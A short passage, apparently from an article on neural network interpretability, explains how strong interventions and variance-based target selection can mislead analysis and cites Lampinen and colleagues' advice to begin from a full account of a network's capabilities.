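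A strong intervention can also mislead in the other direction, by overwhelming a second mechanism that normally contributes to the answer. And researchers usually choose their targets using principal components, regression or clustering, which favour high-variance features. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of what the network can do. In their small network, changing the easy feature's direction leaves every answer about the hard feature intact, so something else in the layer must be producing those answers.
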